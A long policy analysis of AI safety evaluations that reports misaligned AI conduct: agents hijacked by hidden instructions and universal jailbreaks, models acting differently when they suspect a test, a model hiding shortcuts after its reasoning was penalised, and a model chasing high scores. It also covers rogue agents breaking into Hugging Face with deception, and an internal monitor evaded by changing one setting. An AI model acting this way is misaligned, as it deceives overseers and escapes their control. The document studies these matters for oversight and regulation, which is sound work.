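In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with far more malicious requests than American models did. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow harmful instructions that testers had hidden in their tasks.

The policy came before CAISI's evaluation of Chinese models. The Trump administration told CAISI to study those models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Lutnick then presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

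Several purchasing decisions also came before CAISI's report on DeepSeek. Texas, New York, Virginia and the Australian government had all banned DeepSeek from official devices by the end of February 2025, mainly over data security and Chinese government influence. In December 2025, after the report, Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. That law defines the banned products by who developed them and where, so a DeepSeek model would stay banned even if it scored better.

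There are good reasons for a rule based on nationality. If an agency worries that a foreign government could read its data, a model's refusal to explain how to make a bomb doesn't address that risk. But such a rule doesn't protect the agency from an American model that is just as easy to hijack. A purchasing standard based on CAISI's tests could apply to both foreign and American models.

### Results that led to no decision

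The UK AI Security Institute's later result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drew much less reaction than its result for Mythos. GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first score. The American government didn't restrict GPT-5.5, even though it was already widely available.

There are some good explanations for this. By then the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack six times in ten and completed a second simulation that no earlier model had finished. GPT-5.5 also scores well below the version of Mythos that Anthropic gave its partners on Epoch AI's combined index. Mythos was new in April, while GPT-5.5's result confirmed something that officials already knew. And the decision to limit access to Mythos Preview was Anthropic's, not a government's. Still, if three successes out of ten were enough to warn every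 British business about one model, the same score should have raised questions about a model that any customer could use.

By December 2025, UK AISI's red team had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the US government had not used its export powers against any of those systems. Six months later, it used those powers against Fable 5 over a bypass that, according to Anthropic, worked only for a narrow set of tasks. Fable 5 was more capable than the earlier systems, which could justify more caution, but officials never said how capable a model must be for a jailbreak to be a reason to withdraw it rather than a routine defect.

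### Scores, incidents and timing

| Case | Evidence | What followed | Did officials cite the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | Audit of search results | Federal ban on biased rankings | Yes |
| COMPAS | Journalists' statistical audit | Warnings to judges | Yes |
| Mythos Preview in Britain | Government test scores | Letters to businesses and essential services | Yes |
| Mythos Preview in the US | Test scores and Anthropic's claims | Faster work on a voluntary testing order | Not in the order |
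| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A reported jailbreak | 18 days of export controls | Not in detail |
| GPT-5.6 | No published finding | A 13-day limited preview | Only "security concerns" |
| Break-ins during tests | Incidents | Bills, inquiries and subpoenas | Yes, in most cases |
| DeepSeek | Government test scores | No clear decision | Bans rest mainly on other grounds |
| GPT-5.5 | Government test scores | No restriction | No |

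In the 2026 cases, officials gave the least evidence for their most drastic decision. Ofcom linked to a published evaluation when it asked companies to assess their risks, while the Commerce Department gave Anthropic no details when it forced two models offline. The need for secrecy explains some of this, because a letter describing a jailbreak could help people copy it. But the department could have said how serious the finding was without revealing the method.

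Incidents prompted more officials to respond than benchmark scores did. No benchmark result in 2026 drew a response from 15 attorneys general, members of both parties in Congress and the FTC. A legislator can explain a break-in to voters in one sentence and point to a real company as the victim. Existing laws also cover unauthorized access, so prosecutors and consumer agencies know how to handle it, but they have no statute for acting on a benchmark score.

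However, incidents are a poor guide to what the rules should require. Lawmakers cited the Hugging Face break-in to support shutdown powers, licensed audits and voluntary standards for agents, and two of those three ideas were already in draft. One accident can support almost any proposal that might have prevented it. Measurements are more useful for choosing between proposals because they can show how common a problem is and whether a remedy reduces it.

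Political timing had the most influence on how strong American decisions were and when they came. It explains the canceled ceremony in May better than any test does, and it probably explains why OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 while its main competitor was still offline. But it doesn't explain the focus on cybersecurity, which the administration would have had much less reason to adopt without Mythos and the tests that confirmed its abilities.

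These cases probably understate how much testing matters, because an effective finding may leave no public trace. When UK AISI privately tells a developer about a weakness and the developer fixes it before release, the finding doesn't lead to a minister's letter or a bill.

The June order could eventually tie a US government response more directly to a score, because officials set the threshold before they test a model. But the benchmark and threshold are secret, so outsiders won't be able to check whether the score led to a decision.

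## How well tests predict behavior in use

A regulator with access to the government's benchmark scores would still have to judge how well they predict a model's behavior in use. Testers examine one version of a model, with a limited budget, on tasks they have chosen. After release, millions of people use it with other tools, for as long as they like and for purposes the testers may not have considered.

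### Scores rise with effort

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails might have succeeded if the tester had better tools or more patience. A capability score is therefore a lower bound on the model's real ability, and elicitation is the work of raising the score toward that ability. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the British institute's first year of testing, lists the usual methods: rewriting the prompts, adjusting the model's settings, training it on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, or building software around it that gives it internet access and lets it try again. The institute wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a determined attacker could achieve.

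The simplest way to put more effort into a test is to let the model use more tokens, the words or parts of words in which it reads and writes text. An agent working on a hacking task uses tokens for every command, result and line of reasoning. Evaluators cap the total to control costs, and an agent that reaches the cap fails the task.

In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* described tests the institute ran with Irregular, a private evaluator. Recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let them solve about another 8% of the institute's tasks. The institute warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If a law restricted models that scored above 20%, whether it applied to this model would depend on the token limit the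 tester chose.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, measures the effect in working time. The institute estimates the longest hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. Long tasks use the most tokens, so a tight budget cuts short the tasks that regulators worry about most. It also understates progress, since ability among models released over the past year grew about 60% faster when the institute measured it with the larger budget.

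*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks in hacking, software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It found that newer models usually did better at large compute budgets, so testing at a fixed budget can understate the newest models' abilities the most. The researchers want evaluators to publish a curve of scores at different budgets instead of a single number. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the model can do more than its score shows.

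Cost is a weak excuse for stopping tests early. Runs with a 50-million-token limit cost the institute about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

A larger token budget doesn't always help, though. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a hacking benchmark. With a much larger budget, it solved almost no additional tasks because it used the tokens unproductively.

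Elicitation can also make a score too high. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test will overestimate the model, so the British institute keeps the two sets of tasks apart. In one version of their experiments, McFadyen and colleagues told the model after each answer whether it was right and let it submit up to 999 answers. A hacker gets similar feedback, because a break-in either works or doesn't. Someone trying to grow a virus might wait days for a result and still not know what went wrong. A score from this kind of test is a lower bound only for people who would have comparable help.

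### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a tester sends a chatbot 1,000 requests and gets no harmful outputs. If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

If a test shows only that a chatbot's rate of harmful outputs is at most 0.3%, a chatbot with 10 million uses a day could still produce up to 30,000 harmful outputs a day. The true number might be zero, but the test can't rule out 30,000. Lowering the limit to ten a day would take about 3 million trials with no harmful outputs.

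The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the requests are a random sample of real ones, that the grader catches every harmful output, and that the model doesn't change after the test. Real use breaks all four assumptions:

- A thousand requests made by rewording ten questions may contain little more information than ten trials. Ten clean trials leave an upper limit of 26%.
- Most people ask about homework and recipes, so the average rate in use could be far lower than in a test full of dangerous requests. But the few who want to do harm will look for wording that works and share it.
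- If the grader misses half of the harmful outputs, the upper limit doubles to 0.6%.
- Developers update models and filters, sometimes within days.

NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar ones, according to Executive Gov. The 0.3% limit is a claim about the broader population, so it depends on how the tester chose the questions.

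Rare failures also matter more when someone can keep trying. Suppose an attack gets past a chatbot's safeguards 1% of the time. The chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 tries, which a script can make within an hour, the chance rises to about 95%.

This calculation assumes that every try has the same 1% chance of success, regardless of earlier tries. A developer can reduce the attacker's odds by closing an account after ten suspicious requests, while an attacker can improve them by learning from each refusal. If the model lacks the information needed for a dangerous answer, every try will fail.

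Human red teams are expensive, so they usually test each scenario only once, according to AISI. A single try would miss an attack that works 1% of the time in 99 cases out of 100. Even if two equally skilled teams each tried that attack 100 times, there would be a 46% chance that one team succeeded at least once and the other never did. Real teams also differ in skill, time and what they count as a success. The dispute over Fable 5 arose partly from different definitions of success. Earlier testers had been looking for a universal jailbreak and Amazon's researchers, by Anthropic's account, found a narrow one, so both results could be accurate.

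### Does the test measure the risk in the law?

The California and Illinois laws are about catastrophes, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths. Nobody can test for such catastrophes directly, so evaluators measure something easier and argue that it is related. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. NIST warns that claims about AI systems often don't match what the benchmarks measured. For example, a developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test measured only how often it solved math problems correctly.

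*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out that an AI agent that cheats on a hacking test by attacking the test's own computers is showing the skill the test is meant to measure. Its score would be invalid, but the cheating would be good evidence of danger.

The Virology Capabilities Test asks for practical help with difficult laboratory problems. In an early round, the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in their own specialties. A legislator can't infer from this score that the model would turn an amateur into a virologist, because the experts also worked on a screen and the test didn't measure anyone's hands-on laboratory skill.

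An uplift study comes closer to measuring the risk because it compares what people achieve with and without a model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight sets of on-screen tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Some could use the internet and several frontier models from 2025, while others could use only the internet. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds switched between the two conditions from task to task, and the other 47, who had scientific training and programming experience, stayed in one.

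Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's headline claim is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. However, the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored about 60%, compared with 42% for novices using them.

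The advantage disappeared on one long virology task, where novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the work a model could have helped with. The measured advantage therefore depends partly on what materials the comparison group has.

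Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience in the summer of 2025 to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. The tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

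Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In growing cells, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants with models also got further through most procedures. But the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

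Models of about the same generation had alarming results on benchmarks but were only modestly useful in a laboratory. Benchmark questions, usually written by experts in technical language, may overestimate what a novice can get from a model. The trial may underestimate what a more skilled user could do, since 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine.

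The trial is much weaker evidence that the models were safe. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, people with model access succeeded at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as often, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success rate. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Because far fewer did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

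The trial by Hong and colleagues was also out of date when it was published. They finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. They warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Requiring a trial like this by law before every release would produce good evidence, but only after people had stopped using the models tested.

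The US government is now writing advice on such studies. On November 24, 2026, CAISSI published NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) also uses where officials used to write "artificial intelligence". Comments are open until February 22, so regulators can't yet treat the draft as a settled standard. The final guidance would help most if it required researchers to state in advance the smallest effect that would worry them and to recruit enough people to detect it. Otherwise a developer could run a small trial, find no significant difference and present the result as proof of safety.

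Guidance for ordinary benchmarks is at a similar stage. An earlier draft from the center, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) cites an audit of four safety benchmarks for agents in which the conclusions changed with the behavior measured, the metric and the models compared. A developer could exploit this by choosing the combination that makes its model look best.

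### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, could distort AI tests in the same way that a marked police car would distort a speed survey. Drivers slow down when they see the police, so a survey carried out from the car would underestimate how fast people drive.

Researchers usually measure test awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. The rate varies with the test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of hazardous tasks, the reasoning showed signs of test awareness in 19% of single exchanges but only 6% of episodes in which the model controlled a simulated robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

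A model that rarely mentions being tested may still suspect it. UK AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with Opus 4.6, released three months later. When testers asked afterward whether an interaction had been a test, correct detection rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while spontaneous remarks about testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A regulator who saw only the fall in remarks would think the newer model was less aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as a reason to distrust falling rates of such remarks.

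Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect unspoken awareness of being tested from a model's internal activity. They trained an open-weight model to add the symbol § to its answer when it treated a prompt as a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. This let them check three kinds of tool for reading a model's internals, and none consistently beat chance at predicting when the symbol would appear. The model had been trained to behave this way and relied on obvious cues, so detecting awareness in a frontier model could be harder.

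It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behavior. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If those rates held everywhere, and a model suspected a test in half of its test episodes but never in real use, testers would measure an unsafe rate of 31.5%, while the rate in use would be 39%. But the gap between 24% and 39% doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because the episodes that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably supposed to pour a liquid for the evaluation, and then carried out the hazardous pour. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

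The distortion matters most for tests of propensity, which measure what a model tends to do. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown it can do so, whether or not it recognized the test. But good behavior may be partly a response to the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research studied training that reduced covert misbehavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so awareness may explain some of the improvement. *The Evaluation Differential* concludes that developers should narrow their safety claims once they have evidence that a model behaves differently in tests.

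Reading a model's reasoning can also mislead auditors if training has penalized what the model writes there. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training accident in which it mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what a model wrote in its reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning. An auditor who relies on that reasoning should ask whether the developer has ever rewarded or penalized the model for what it writes there.

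### Old questions and new versions

Test questions sometimes appear online, where they can end up in a model's training data. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from two of the benchmarks posted there in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early. If a model has memorized 30 of 100 answers and would get half of the remaining 70 right, it scores 65% instead of 50%. Leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, and safer than it is on a test of safe behavior.

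Private test questions are the obvious remedy. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that a new NIST program will grade models on data that only it provides.

Benchmarks also become too easy. Once every new model scores 98%, the test can't show which one is more dangerous or whether the next is a large step up. The success rate in Irregular's hardest category of hacking tasks rose from almost zero to about 60%, so that category may not stay useful for long. Evaluators respond by writing longer, more realistic tasks, but these are expensive, so there are few of them. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems from an advanced mathematics benchmark, so one extra solution raised a model's score by eight points. Security tests also become outdated because defenders fix old flaws and attackers find new ones.

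Even a good result applies only to the version the evaluator tested. UK AISI recommends testing again after a significant update, a new tool such as web search, or further training for a special purpose. Outsiders can also change what an old model can do by inventing better software to run it. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a higher average doesn't guarantee that every safeguard or ability has improved.

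Taylor compares current practice to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line. Chipmakers measure at each step, so they learn which step failed while they can still act on it. Taylor wants government evaluators to work alongside developers in the same way, which would also make it easier to test each new version.

### How evaluators can compensate

Defenders of testing know about these problems and have practical answers to most of them. The simplest is to run more tests. Ten thousand clean trials instead of 1,000 would lower the upper limit from 0.3% to 0.03%, or from 30,000 harmful outputs a day to 3,000. Repeating the tests after every update would catch some changes. However, repetition would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

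Using several testing methods helps because they fail for different reasons. UK AISI has described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days and cover many areas. If they produce a surprising result, staff spend one or two weeks on custom elicitation and some expert red-teaming. The most worrying models get several weeks of work, which can include an uplift study. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it relies on the automated tests to identify which models need more testing. If a model does badly on them because of a small budget, it doesn't reach the second tier. The institute acknowledged that it didn't know how well results at one tier predict results at the next.

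Monitoring after release can find failures too rare to show up in a test of practical size. If a chatbot produces a harmful output once in a million uses, a tester who sends 1,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of seeing one. At 10 million uses a day, the chatbot would produce about ten a day on average. Someone still has to recognize them, and a developer can't monitor people who run a downloaded copy on their own computers. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent a first catastrophe.

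Safety margins are the best answer for catastrophic dangers. A regulator can require stronger safeguards well before a model reaches an unacceptable level of ability, but it is hard to decide how early. Aircraft engineers can set a margin for a wing because they can calculate the load it will bear, but in the British hacking tests, changing the token budget alone changed the estimated ability sevenfold. A regulator worried about 14-hour hacking tasks who had only low-budget results would have needed to act when those results reached 2 hours. A margin that wide would also burden some harmless models, which is easier to justify when the danger is a pathogen than when it is bad tax advice.

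### Claims that a test can support

Tests better support rules that impose a duty after a bad result than rules that remove one after a good result. A model that completes a harmful task in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been held back by a small budget, a poorly written prompt or bad luck.

| Claim | Can a test support it? |
|---|---|
| This model can break into a small, undefended network | Yes, with a reproduced success |
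| This model complies with more malicious requests than that one | Yes, if both faced the same requests under the same conditions |
| Fewer than 0.3% of this model's outputs are harmful | Only for this version, and for requests like those in the sample |
| This model gives novices little help in a laboratory | Only with a large trial, and only for similar users and tasks |
| This model can't help anyone make a pathogen | No |
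| This model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe | No |

The federal draft on AI auditors uses the last claim as its standard. Whether that claim is true depends partly on how many people will try to misuse the model and how well society's other defenses will work, and no test of the model can measure either.

Narrow claims hold up best. The AI Security Institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. It restricted the estimate to its own testing setup, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its collection. A regulator could use this estimate to require better safeguards for any model that does as well under the same conditions. The estimate would be a poor reason to exempt a model that does worse, especially since the institute says the token limit was too low to show what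 frontier models can do.

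## Whether outside evaluators get enough access and independence

A regulator who relies on an outside evaluator's claim needs to know what the company let the evaluator see, who chose the evaluator, who paid for the work and whether the company could change the report.

### What each level of access can establish

If a company claims that its chatbot won't help anyone make a pathogen, an evaluator with black-box access can disprove the claim by eliciting one dangerous answer. But if every answer is harmless, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the dangerous information or has it and refuses to provide it.

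*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) explains that white-box access allows stronger attacks and further training. This can help evaluators determine whether a chatbot that refuses dangerous questions is able to answer them. An evaluator could use harmless examples to train the chatbot to stop refusing, then repeat the questions. If it now gives working instructions, the knowledge was already in the model, and anyone who stole the weights could extract it the same way.

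An evaluator can learn little from the weights about how the company built and tested the model. That takes outside-the-box access, which includes access to the company's records. The records might show, for example, that staff ran the pathogen test five times with different prompts and published only the lowest score. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had and what methods they used.

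A company's records also omit problems that the company failed to detect. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic model nicknamed "Hacker-Opus" that pursued high scores instead of the goals its developers intended. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment, but the model showed a strong tendency to join in when placed in a simulation of the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who read only the automated results would have missed this, so evaluators need to run their own tests.

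Testing only the finished model can also hide how its behavior changed during training. In one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator with copies saved during training could look for the cause of this rise instead of seeing only the final rate.

The deepest access so far has been to a developer's working systems. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work with the company's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example,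 the monitor checked only activity labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting was enough to avoid it. Evaluators could not have found this weakness by questioning the public chatbot.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the legal minimum because it provides evidence from the system itself, whereas documents can be wrong or out of date. Black-box tests also work on any kind of model, and they expose fewer trade secrets and give attackers less to exploit than deeper access does. These are reasons to guarantee black-box access widely, but they don't show that it is enough for a regulator deciding whether a company's internal safeguards work.

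### Six days at OpenAI

METR's second assessment inside a company attracted much more attention. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The two groups published a 91-page analysis on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own account, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

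METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of its investigation at OpenAI. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, worked there for six days in total. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice so that it could answer questions about the data and give them more of it. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behavior.

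The agreement excluded much of what a regulator would want to know. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went or whether the planned fixes would help. They also did not study how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent's disallowed internet access in late May, a month before the period under investigation began. The investigators therefore also couldn't judge whether the company should have acted sooner.

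They didn't check OpenAI's own report either, and didn't see it before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. A legislator who reads both reports should not assume that METR confirmed what OpenAI wrote.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. METR states on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without this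 statement, readers could not tell whether OpenAI had removed trade secrets or findings.

Getting more data changed the investigators' conclusions. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and reasoned. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, it provided a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood wrote that the team's understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" after that. If OpenAI had kept to the original two-day plan, the investigators would have had only about a fifth of the transcripts, and some of their conclusions would probably have been wrong.

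The three investigators could not read everything in the time they had, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the break-in. These agents produced more than a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, so METR worries that the report may be too charitable about their deception. The investigators noticed no case of Sol lying but could not rule it out.

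A second model would have been a useful check. An open-weight model from another developer, running on OpenAI's own computers, could have reviewed a sample without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor.

### Was it a good precedent?

METR thinks the investigation "sets an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought in outside investigators while its own inquiry was still under way, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with them, and gave them more data several times when they asked. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

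Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders and call the investigators some of the most respected people in their field. But they object that a company with a large stake in the outcome "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". OpenAI also decides what to do about the findings. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, agrees that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies volunteering to bring in outsiders or share data.

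The two readings are compatible because they rest on different standards. OpenAI's terms were generous compared with what developers usually allow, but weak compared with a plane crash investigation, in which the manufacturer doesn't choose the investigators. Under the same terms, a company with something to hide could have ended the investigation after two days.

In late July, METR had described what a full inquiry would need, which was much more than the investigators got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarizes the proposal.

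| What METR says a full inquiry needs | What the investigators had in August |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind most of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
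| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days |

METR would also like investigators to run ablation tests, in which they retrain a model without part of its training data and see how its behavior changes. These tests could show whether a particular kind of training caused the misbehavior, but retraining can be expensive.

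OpenAI withheld the unreleased model because it had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and it told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Disabling a model that has just broken into another company is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same again or whether a proposed fix works on it. A law could require developers to preserve such a model and let investigators run it under tight security.

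### "Employee-like" access in practice

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar commitment. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models).

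Some of the pilots are much larger than the August investigation. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is about 500 days of work in total, compared with 18 in August. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

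*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and review selected internal tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal. The public could see results for a released chatbot but none for the model most like the one behind the break-in. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, but it oversees the company and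 is not a regulator.

Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Employees who are worried about safety are unlikely to speak freely under these rules.

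Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that staff help evaluators "find your blind spots". She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

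Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms, under which evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar work and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings that were merely embarrassing.

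Developers have reasonable objections to this much access. Evaluators working on site will come across trade secrets, even by accident, and may uncover something that leads to a lawsuit. Supervising them also takes up engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues propose reducing these risks by vetting evaluators, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But the delay needs a fixed limit, or a company could postpone a damaging report by fixing the problem slowly.

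### Who pays, who chooses and who knows whom

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the August investigation, but it accepted free credits for OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. This is a smaller conflict of interest than a fee, because the credits were for running the investigation and were not income. But a company that supplies the credits can decide how much investigating an outsider can afford. At the same rate, a 60-day inquiry would use about $4 million in credits. OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could use its models, and raised the limit tenfold between the first visit and the third.

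Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire is less clearly an outside evaluator, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Rules about fees wouldn't cover the conflict of interest when a developer might buy its evaluator.

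Evaluators' personal ties became an issue in September. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that critics had singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for being close to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

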